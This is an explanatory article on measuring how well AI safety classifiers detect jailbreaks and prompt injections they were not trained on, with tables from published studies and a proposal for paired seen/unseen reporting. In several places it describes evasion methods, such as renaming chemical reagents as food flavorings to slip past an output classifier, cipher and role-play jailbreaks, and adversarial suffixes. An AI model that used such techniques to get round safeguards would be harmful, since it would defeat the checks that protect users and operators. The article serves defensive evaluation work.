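# Reporting Seen and Unseen Attack Performance for AI Safety Classifiers

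## Safety classifiers and what counts as an unseen attack

A safety classifier is a model or rule that labels a prompt to an AI system, or the system's output, as harmful or safe. Companies that offer large language models run classifiers alongside them because refusal training alone does not stop a determined user. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried a large set of attacks about chemical weapons on a version of Anthropic's Claude with only refusal training, and 86% of them worked. With classifiers checking both prompts and answers, fewer than 5% did.

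The two main types of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, for example by presenting the request as fiction or writing it in a cipher. A prompt injection is an instruction that a third party plants in a web page, email or file so that a model processing the text will follow it. Vendors offer classifiers against both, under names such as guardrail, guard model, detector and filter.

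How well a classifier performs depends heavily on which attacks are used to test it. A seen attack comes from the same datasets or attack families that the makers used to build or tune the classifier. An attack family is a group of attacks that work by the same mechanism, such as role-play or encoding. An unseen attack played no part in building or tuning the classifier. Classifiers usually do much better on seen attacks, and *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) points out that the standard test takes its prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. Weak classifiers can now delay a product's release. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to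 address security*).

### Where a classifier sits and how developers train it

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing company Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes two basic places for a classifier. An input classifier checks the prompt before it reaches the model, and blocking there also saves the cost of generating an answer. An output classifier checks the answer before it reaches the user, which helps when an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful result. Some products use only one of the two.

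A classifier can also work inside the model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, lists this as a third position, between input and output. Such a classifier looks for patterns that go with harmful requests in the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes between prompt and answer. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Probes need almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes work behind the misuse probes in the public versions of Google's Gemini model, and reports that existing probe designs performed poorly when inputs went from short to long. Researchers call such a difference between the training data and the data a classifier later receives a distribution shift.

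Developers combine these positions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could beat Anthropic's earlier classifiers by telling the model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavorings. An output classifier given only the answer then had nothing suspicious to flag. The team switched to a classifier that takes the prompt and the answer together. They later added a linear probe, which uses little compute, to screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges on to the more compute-intensive check.

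What a classifier has "seen" depends on how it was trained. Sharma and colleagues began with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that sets out harmful topics (purifying restricted chemicals) and related harmless ones (explaining high-school chemistry). A language model without refusal training then generated prompts and answers for every topic. The team multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in jailbreak techniques, and had another model generate new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. They then added ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms, and fine-tuned language models on all of this data.

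Meta built *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024) with a simpler process, training a small existing language model on public collections of attacks and harmless text, injections the developers made themselves, and material from attacks on earlier versions. Both recipes start from attacks the developers know about. With the Anthropic recipe, however, an outsider would need more than a list of training prompts to work out which attacks count as seen, because the generating model was also given descriptions of whole techniques.

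### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most classifiers produce a score for each input rather than a verdict. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags every input that scores above it. Two rates describe the result:

detection rate = attacks above the threshold ÷ all attacks

false-positive rate = harmless inputs above the threshold ÷ all harmless inputs

The share of attacks that the classifier misses is one minus the detection rate. Operators normally set the classifier's threshold by first choosing the false positive rate they will allow. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this procedure. The operator scores a set of harmless prompts and puts the threshold at the score that only the allowed share of them exceeds. With an allowed rate of 1% and 1,000 harmless prompts, ten prompts score above the threshold.

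A detection rate is meaningless without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, because a classifier can reach 100% detection by flagging everything. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested against thousands of hours of human attacks held up well, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Their improved version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and the later system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

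A classifier's false-positive rate depends on the harmless inputs used to measure it. Tehabsim and colleagues studied detectors that use internal activations, and set the thresholds to allow 5% false positives on Dolly, a clean dataset of written instructions. They then tested the detectors on ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, MTK, wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on the language model it was protecting. When the researchers reset the threshold using real users' prompts, false positives returned to about 5%, but on one model (Llama-2) the same detector's average detection rate across the same twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

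Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC (also written AUROC), the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC is useful for comparing scoring methods, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would use. For a family of attacks that append an odd string of characters to the request, Tehabsim and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.942 on Llama-2 and 0.918 on Llama-3. These look respectable, but at the 5% false-positive budget MTK caught only 11.4% of the attacks on Llama-2 and 0.2% on Llama-3. Most of the Llama-2 attacks scored just below the threshold, so allowing a false-positive rate of 7.6% instead of 5.4% would have raised detection from 11.4% to 100%.

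The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal against the whole system. An attempt succeeds only if it passes the classifier, overcomes the model's own refusals and yields harmful content. Wang and colleagues therefore report it separately from the share of attacks that pass the guardrail. One rate cannot substitute for the other, as an experiment by Sharma and colleagues shows. They replayed a sample of their testers' prompts against different configurations. Only about 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, probably because the testers had altered their questions so much to get past the filters. Refusal training brought the figure to about 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and input and output classifiers together to 0.5%. Most of the attacks would have failed with no classifier present, so the 2% figure does not mean that the input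 classifier detected 98% of them.

### Five grades of "unseen"

An attack can be new to a classifier in several respects, and they differ a lot in difficulty.

The weakest grade of unseen attack is a new prompt from a dataset also used for training. Developers split the dataset at random, train the classifier on one part and test it on the rest. No test prompt appears in training, but each shares its source, formatting and often template with prompts that do. Meta built its main evaluation set this way and acknowledged that the examples could count as "in-distribution".

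The next kind of unseen attack comes from a new dataset that the developers leave out of training entirely. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), which compares jailbreak classifiers that need little compute, includes a split that uses four sources for training and five others for testing. About 97% of the prompts in that test set are jailbreaks. Only about a hundred are harmless, so a single false alarm moves the false-positive rate by about one percentage point. A test of this kind needs new harmless prompts as much as new attacks.

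A new dataset may still consist largely of attack techniques that the classifier saw in training. To test it on an unseen attack family, developers have to keep a whole mechanism out of training. Sharma and colleagues came close to this with 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and text transformations absent from their training pipeline. However, the boundaries of a family are partly a matter of judgment. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) points to two published attacks, PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, that both work by giving the request an academic pretext. A tester would put them in separate families when sorting by name, but might not when sorting by mechanism.

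A definition based on date is easier to check. It counts an attack as unseen if it was first published after the classifier's training data ended. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on the first month of a ten-month record of jailbreaks and harmless prompts from 2023. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. But a recently published attack can use an old mechanism. Dabas and colleagues extracted 16,901 attack "skills" from 32 papers and reduced them to about 400 basic ones. Using only skills from papers published before 15 August 2024, they could largely rebuild later attacks as combinations of a few skills. A test by date therefore mixes new techniques with recombinations of old ones, in proportions that depend on what attackers happened to publish.

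The hardest type of unseen attack is an adaptive attack, which someone develops against the specific classifier being tested, using what they know or learn about it. A static test cannot include adaptive attacks because its list of attacks is fixed.

These grades overlap, and a single test set can contain several. For instance, the 5,681 attempts from Anthropic include some designed to get around classifiers. Saying how an attack is new is more informative than giving it a rank.

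A customer can't tell from the usual label, "held-out", what was missing from the training data. A vendor who tests on new prompts from datasets used in training can truthfully use the label, because nobody trained on those prompts. Fomin measured how much easier such a test can be. He trained a simple probe on a collection of attack and harmless datasets, and it reached an AUC of 0.997 on held-out prompts from those datasets. When he left out each whole dataset in turn and tested on that, the AUC was 0.912. The probability of ranking an attack below a harmless prompt was roughly thirty times higher, at 8.8% instead of 0.3%. Sharma and colleagues also write "held-out", but they mean techniques missing from the training data, which is a much stronger claim.

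### The paired report

Suppose a hypothetical classifier, at a threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate, catches 950 of 1,000 seen attacks (95%) and 120 of 200 unseen ones (60%). The seen-unseen gap is the detection rate on seen attacks minus the detection rate on unseen attacks at the same threshold, which here is 35 percentage points. The classifier misses 5% of seen attacks and 40% of unseen ones, so an unseen attack is eight times as likely to get past it.

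If the vendor pooled the two sets, it could report 1,070 catches out of 1,200, or 89%, and could push that number towards 95% by adding more seen attacks. Because the unseen set has only 200 attacks, the 95% confidence interval around its 60% catch rate runs from about 53% to 67%, and the gap between seen and unseen performance could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 42 points. Even that range assumes that the 200 attacks are independent, which variations on a single template are not.

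Under the proposal, makers of safety classifiers would publish a paired report that gives detection rates on seen and unseen attacks side by side, at the same threshold, along with the false-positive rate. The report would also state in what way the unseen attacks are new. For the invented classifier, the report would list 95% detection on new prompts from the training datasets, 60% detection on, for example, attack families absent from training, and a 1% false-positive rate.

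Meta published something close to this in July 2024, in the model card for Prompt Guard:

| Test set | Relation to the training data | Detection rate | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | New prompts, same datasets | 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.997 |
| Jailbreaks in English | New dataset | 97.5% | 3.9% | 0.975 |
| Jailbreaks with machine translations | New dataset, eight more languages | 91.5% | 5.3% | 0.959 |
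| Injections hidden in documents | New dataset | 71.4% | 1.0% | 0.966 |

Detection falls by only 2.4 points on a new English dataset, but the false-positive rate rises almost tenfold. An operator would have to raise the threshold to bring that rate back to 0.4%, which would lower detection further, by an amount Meta did not give. In the last row, the false-positive rate stays near 1% and detection falls instead, while the AUC is almost the same as for the English jailbreaks.

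## Experiments that hold out whole datasets or attack families

Researchers can find out how much a classifier depends on its training sources by removing one, retraining the classifier and testing it on the removed source. Because they choose what to remove, they know in what way the test attacks are new. Most of these experiments remove whole datasets, and some remove whole attack families.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

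Fomin ran the most thorough dataset experiment, which first appeared in February 2026 and which he has since revised. He collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections hidden in emails or in the output of software tools, and attempts to get a chatbot to reveal a secret password. The harmless ones include office emails from Enron and several collections of ordinary instructions. One dataset had only 114 prompts, so he merged it with a similar one, which left 17 datasets to hold out.

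Fomin's classifiers are linear probes on a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. He scored them in two ways. For ordinary cross-validation he mixed the prompts from all datasets, divided them into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated until every part had served as the test. For leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation he divided the prompts by source:

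LODO score for dataset i = score on dataset i of a classifier trained on all datasets except i

An AUC needs both attacks and harmless prompts, and many of the datasets have only one. Fomin therefore pooled the predictions from all 17 rounds before computing the AUC.

| Language model under the probe | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Published gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
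| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded AUCs in the last row imply a gap of 16.9 points rather than 16.5.) The four probes score within 0.3 points of each other under cross-validation, but the best and worst differ by nine points under LODO. A buyer who had only the cross-validation scores could not tell which probes were best and worst under LODO.

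Some of the lost AUC may come from pooling scores that are not comparable, rather than from failure to recognize new attacks. The pooled LODO figure combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, and the best threshold was 0.01 for some held-out datasets and 0.73 for another. Such mismatches lower a pooled AUC even if each probe correctly ranks the prompts within a dataset. They still matter to an operator, who has to set the threshold before the new attacks arrive.

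Six of the datasets come with an official test split. For these, Fomin could compare accuracy on new prompts from a dataset that was in training with accuracy when the whole dataset was missing:

| Dataset | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
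| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so the gaps between them are approximate, but they still show why unseen accuracy should be reported alongside seen accuracy. The probe scores 79.4% on mosscap and 77.7% on deepset when it has not trained on them. When they are in the training data, mosscap becomes almost trivial for the probe but deepset is still hard, so only the mosscap result indicates a strong dependence on the training source.

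Results also vary a lot between attacks of the same type. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when each was held out of training. Results also depend on the language model. With InjecAgent, a dataset of injections planted in tool outputs, held out, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. The average over the 17 datasets is therefore a poor guide to how a probe will perform on a new one.

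### How a classifier comes to recognize the dataset

Of the 17 datasets, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. A classifier can label prompts from those 11 correctly by recognizing which dataset they come from, without learning anything about attacks. For example, if every training prompt formatted as an Enron email is harmless, the classifier can learn to label that format harmless. This shortcut raises scores in ordinary cross-validation because the test prompts have the same formats.

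The datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the source of each prompt. It was right 89.1% of the time using a model's raw activations and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as role-play or a request about explosives.

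To estimate how many of an attack classifier's features depend on particular datasets, Fomin defined a retention score. Let w be the weight that the classifier gives a feature when it trains on everything, and w(without i) the weight when dataset i is missing. Then

retention = the lowest value of w(without i) ÷ w, over all datasets i

A feature with retention near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset Fomin removes. He counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention falls below 0.5, meaning that removing a single dataset cuts its weight by more than half. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The Llama share depends heavily on the cutoff, rising from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active far more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so they would have looked like real signs of an attack to anyone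 who had not retrained the classifier.

A feature can have low retention without being spurious. If only one dataset contains injections in tool outputs, a good feature for detecting them will lose its weight when that dataset is held out. It is also unclear whether the shortcuts explain the gap. Deleting all 14 from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features took over. In an earlier abstract, Fomin gave the number of shortcuts as part of the reason classifiers fail to generalize, but the revised paper explicitly declines to say that shortcuts cause the gap. The one-sided datasets explain at most part of the gap, which still averaged 12.5 points of accuracy on five datasets that contain a fair share of both attacks and harmless prompts.

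Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, including training the classifier against an opponent that tries to identify the dataset, giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes, and deleting shortcut features. They changed the aggregate LODO result by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The most direct remedy, removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, did worst. It raised accuracy on one set of email injections by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Fomin thinks the information that identifies datasets partly overlaps with the information that identifies attacks. If so, removing the first would also remove some of the second.

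*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that probes rely on surface cues. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes on seven language models, using one set of harmless instructions and one set of malicious questions each time. The probes were about 99% accurate on new prompts from the same two sets. On HarmBench and AdvBench, which they had not trained on, detection was between 0% and 43%, and probes on the largest models did no better than probes on the small ones. These results are much worse than Fomin's, probably because the probes saw only one source of attacks. On HarmBench, for example, the best probe in *False Sense of Security* reached 30.5%, while Fomin's Llama probe reached 42.8% after training on 16 other datasets.

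To find out what the probes had learned, the team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless questions. When GPT-4o rephrased the same questions, the share fell to between 0% and 17%. The probes had evidently learned how the malicious datasets phrase their requests. They also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of innocent questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. A simple count of words and word pairs did nearly as well as the probes on the original test, which suggests that a classifier can do well on that test without understanding harm.

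Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor. His main finding counts against his own probes, and his code is public, so the commercial interest matters mostly where he compares a probe with other companies' guardrails. In his list of contributions, he claims that the probe beats Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on indirect injections at an equal false-positive rate. But in his detailed results, at Prompt Guard 2's false-positive rate of 0.4%, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of these injections and the probe caught 20.5%.

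### One fixed split, and the problem of difficulty

A year earlier, *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) used a single fixed split instead of rotating through the datasets. It compared 15 defenses, four of which the IBM team trained itself: a random forest, which combines many simple decision rules about single words, and fine-tuned versions of three small language models. The test prompts included 11,387 from the datasets used for training, 1,844 of them malicious, and 10,703 from held-out datasets, only 376 of them malicious.

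| Classifier | Detection, training datasets | Detection, new datasets | False positives, training datasets | False positives, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 61.8% | 39.6% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| BERT | 91.7% | 74.7% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 75.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 91.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |

The false-positive rates follow from the detection rates, precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) and sample counts that Zizzo and colleagues published. All four classifiers detected a smaller share of attacks on the new datasets, and the three language models also raised several times as many false alarms per harmless prompt. DeBERTa's detection rate fell by only 5.3 points, but its false-positive rate rose about sevenfold, so the change in detection alone overstates its robustness.

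Many benchmarks lead with accuracy, which hides this drop in detection. The random forest's accuracy rose from 93.8% to 97.9% on the new datasets, even though it caught far fewer attacks. Only 3.5% of the new prompts were attacks, so a filter that flagged nothing would have been 96.5% accurate.

The comparison also used only 376 attacks, so its estimate of DeBERTa's gap is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 8 points. The new attacks resembled attacks in the training data. They included a set of "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell the chatbot to play a character without rules. IBM removed duplicates, but the training data already contained a large collection of jailbreaks from the internet that used the same technique.

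Two test sets may differ in difficulty as well as novelty. IBM's split had no bearing on what the other 11 defenses had seen, so their results give some idea of how much this matters. Detection by Meta's Llama Guard 2 fell from 73.3% on the first set to 49.7% on the second, but ProtectAI's detector rose from 21.7% to 55.1%, and IBM's own Granite Guardian from 91.6% to 94.4%. The second set was evidently harder for some systems and easier for others, so a fall of 10 or 20 points could come from the sets' contents alone. All four of the classifiers trained on the first set did worse on the second, which makes novelty a likely cause but doesn't show how much of each gap it accounts for. Fomin's per-dataset comparison has less of this problem because the same dataset appears on both sides.

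### Holding out attack families

Computer vision researchers dealt with the difficulty problem some years before jailbreaks existed. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied attacks that alter an image so that a classifier mislabels it. The usual defense, adversarial training, trains the classifier on attacked images. Researchers usually tested it with the same kind of attack, most often one that changes every pixel slightly. The team built a test from six other kinds of attack, including simulated fog, simulated snow and warping, and asked developers not to train on them.

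Some attacks are simply stronger than others, so the team scaled each result by what a purpose-built defense could achieve:

UAR = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at six attack strengths) ÷ (sum of the best accuracies that models trained on that attack reached at the same strengths)

UAR stands for unforeseen adversarial robustness. A score of 100 means the model resists an attack as well as a model trained specifically against it. The mean score over the six held-out attacks gives a single figure for performance on unseen attacks.

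One result strongly supports publishing both figures. The team doubled the maximum strength of the standard pixel attack used in training. This raised the score on that attack from 82.6 to 89.1 but lowered the mean score on the six held-out attacks from 42.2 to 37.5. A developer who tracked only the seen figure would have counted this as progress. Training on two kinds of attack at once took about twice as much computation and raised the best held-out score only from 50.7 to 50.9. Defenses also made the models worse on ordinary images. *Position* (2024), a review from five years later, reports the same trade-off for newer methods, where strengthening the defense improves resistance to unforeseen attacks but lowers accuracy on clean images.

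*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports seen and unseen results separately for language models. It tests how well a developer can block a jailbreak strategy after observing only a few examples of it. The best method used a language model to write up to 1,000 imitations of each observed jailbreak, then fine-tuned an input classifier on them, with the threshold set to keep refusals of harmless prompts at their former level. After one example from each of six strategies, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% relative to its original level on the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions of them.

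These altered versions are closer to the training data than an unseen family would be. In the cipher strategy, for instance, the classifier was trained on requests in a Caesar cipher or ASCII code and tested on Morse code. Even this small change affected how the defenses compared. Text-matching rules written by a language model reduced successful attacks more than 15-fold on the strategies as observed, nearly as well as the fine-tuned classifier. They lost much more of their effect than the classifier did on the altered versions, as one would expect of rules that match particular strings.

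In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 sessions, some under attack, in which an AI agent used software tools. They sorted the attacks into seven families based on risk categories from the security organization OWASP, then trained detectors leaving out one family at a time. They also held out harmless sessions from the same tool servers as the missing attacks, so that a detector could not succeed by recognizing the server. The best detector, a fine-tuned Llama model, reached an average AUC of 0.922 on the held-out families, and the best versions of three other types reached between 0.81 and 0.874.

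King and colleagues also ran a set of off-the-shelf security rules that required no training on their data. It scored 0.565 in the ordinary test and 0.572 in the held-out one. This gives no sign that the held-out test was inherently harder, but it is a weak control because both scores are close to guessing. Holding out families also changed which design performed best. In the ordinary test, all ten detectors did best when they had both the agent's conversation and a log of its low-level system calls. On unseen families, three of the ten, including the best detector overall, did best with the system calls alone. The families overlap somewhat, as OWASP's prompt-injection category appears in three of the seven.

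A detector can perform well on attack families missing from its training data. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) evaluates AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make a model reveal its operator's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was left out of training in turn, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the omitted attacks on average and flagged no harmless prompts. The task is narrow because all four families have the same goal, so their prompts may resemble each other. The zero false-positive rate counts as seen performance, because the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts.

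A new family is not necessarily a harder test than a new dataset. Fomin repeated his experiment with whole categories missing:

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset missing | Accuracy, whole category missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The probe did much worse on harmful requests when both AdvBench and HarmBench were removed from training, and Fomin found that these two datasets produce similar activations. For jailbreaks and injections, also removing the related datasets made almost no difference, though accuracy rose by 9.9 points on one set of email injections. The datasets in those categories apparently had so little in common that training on one did not help with another. Datasets with the same label can therefore be largely unrelated, which is the reverse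 of the problem that Dabas and colleagues found with family names.

### What happens when a missing family is added

Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse, by adding an attack family instead of holding it out. Tehabsim and colleagues did this with MTK, which compares each prompt with a bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. They replaced 200 of the malicious examples with attacks that end in an odd string of characters, the family that MTK had largely missed on the two Llama models, and reset the threshold to allow 5% false positives. As a control, they swapped in 200 ordinary malicious prompts instead.

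| Model protected | New family, before | New family, after | Other 11 families, before | Other 11 families, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |

On Llama-3, the control left detection of the family at 0.2%, so the jump came from the 200 new examples and not from replacing old ones. This is clear evidence that detection depends on the sources of the training data. However, detection of the other 11 families fell on every model, and on Mistral the change made nearly everything worse. A vendor that patches its classifier after a new attack therefore cannot assume that its earlier figures for unseen attacks still hold.

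The same study gives a reason to distrust any single held-out number. When the researchers redrew the bank at random from the same sources and changed nothing else, Mistral's detection of the suffix family ranged from 0% to 100%. Overall AUC had varied relatively little across repeated runs of the full setup. For all four models, the random seed that MTK's developers published ranked first or second out of 50 on average AUC. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose it, but they recommend reporting results over several draws. A paired report could reasonably require the same.

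### Who can run a held-out test

All of these designs require someone to retrain the classifier. IBM could report meaningful seen and unseen figures for only four of the 15 defenses in its study, because those were the only ones whose training data it knew. Fomin could run Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard on his datasets but could not remove a dataset from their training. Outsiders testing a closed product often do not know which public datasets the vendor used, so they have to use newly written prompts.

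Vendors can run the test on their own products. Fomin's method needs one training run per dataset, which takes minutes with a linear probe but could be impractical with a large fine-tuned model. A vendor that generates its training data, as Anthropic does, would also have to remove the held-out technique from the descriptions it gives the generating model. The underlying language model may also have seen public attack datasets in pretraining, in which case leaving them out of the classifier's training does not make them entirely new.

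A LODO score comes from classifiers that were each trained without one of the datasets, whereas the vendor's product is presumably trained on all of them. The score estimates how well classifiers built the same way perform on data from a new source, and the finished product may do somewhat better or worse.

The larger limitation is that the attacks stay fixed. Fomin warns that a classifier with a small LODO gap may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it, and Tehabsim and colleagues restrict their study to attackers who submit published jailbreaks without adapting them to the detector. In Fomin's test, a HarmBench request that the probe flags counts as a success, but an actual attacker would reword the request and send it again.

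## Tests with newly written and altered prompts

Outsiders can test any product, even one they cannot retrain, by comparing its results on newly written prompts with its results on public ones. However, a newly written prompt can differ from a public one in many ways besides being new.

### Ten guardrails on public and new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten openly available guardrail models on 1,445 English prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections, including the JailbreakBench benchmark, jailbreaks that users had posted online in 2022 and 2023, and ordinary conversations from the OpenAssistant project. Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Just over half of those 145 give a harmful request a professional setting, such as academic research (47 prompts) or corporate security testing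 (28).

Young compared nine of the guardrails on both sets, and all nine did worse on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public set, 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new one. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young interprets the drops as a sign of overfitting to public benchmarks and possibly of contamination (test prompts in the training data), though he acknowledges that he cannot prove contamination. He does not establish which public prompts each developer trained on, so treating the public set as "seen" is an assumption.

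These figures are accuracies rather than detection rates, and the two sets contain very different shares of attacks. Subtracting the new prompts from his totals of 935 harmful and 510 harmless leaves 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in the public set. The new set has 135 harmful prompts and only 10 harmless ones. (The rows of his dataset table sum to 1,545 rather than 1,445, because the harmless prompts in it add up to 610. His breakdown of errors by category has 510, which also fits the published accuracies better.)

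The mix of classes matters because

accuracy = harmful share × detection rate + harmless share × (1 − false-positive rate)

A filter that never flagged anything would score 38.5% on the public set and 6.9% on the new one. It would have a "generalization gap" of almost 32 points even though it detected no attacks in either set.

The published totals are enough to correct for most of this. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B caught 21.8% of all 935 harmful prompts, or about 204. On the new set it was right on 24.8% of 145 prompts, or 36. Between 0 and 10 of those 36 were harmless prompts, so it caught between 26 and 36 of the 135 new attacks, which is 19% to 27%. That leaves 168 to 178 of the 800 public attacks, or 21% to 22%. The same calculation for the other guardrails gives the last three columns of this table:

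| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Reported gap (points) | Detection, public | Detection, new | Detection gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% | 53 to 62 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% | 39 to 48 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% | 22 to 31 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% | 18 to 27 |
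| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% | 0 to 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% | −6 to 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% | 3 to 12 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% | −4 to 5 |

(WildGuard's 41.5% does not correspond to a whole number of prompts out of 145, so its row is approximate.)

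Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point gap nearly disappears. The model labels almost everything safe, which raises its accuracy much more on a set that is 38% harmless than on one that is 7% harmless. Qwen3Guard's gap does not shrink. If it classified the ten new harmless prompts about as accurately as the other harmless ones, it got nine right and caught 40 of the 135 new attacks, or 30%. Its detection gap would then be about 61 points, slightly more than the reported figure.

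The ranges reflect only uncertainty about the ten harmless prompts. With 135 new attacks, sampling error adds roughly eight percentage points either way to each detection rate. Ten harmless prompts are far too few to measure a false-positive rate on new material, so the study cannot provide that part of a paired report.

### Other causes of the gap

After correcting for class mix, a gap of more than 50 points remains for Qwen3Guard and about 40 for WildGuard. These gaps are too large to be chance, but novelty isn't necessarily the cause. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a taxonomy of ways test data leaks, lists five things that jointly affect a score: the system, the testing setup, the effort put into drawing out the system's abilities, the population of test items, and contamination. Several of these differ, or could differ, between Young's two sets.

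The effect of contamination varies widely. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose developers discovered, only when they compared the texts directly, that 899 of the 900 prompts in the PL-Guard benchmark were in their training data. On that benchmark, the classifier reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision) of 0.997 for telling safe from unsafe text. On four other public test sets, after the developers had removed every exact match with the training data, F1 was between 0.56 and 0.67. Not all of the difference is due to memorization, because the four sets cover other tasks, such as judging forum posts, and define harm differently. The developers nevertheless excluded the PL-Guard result from their claims.

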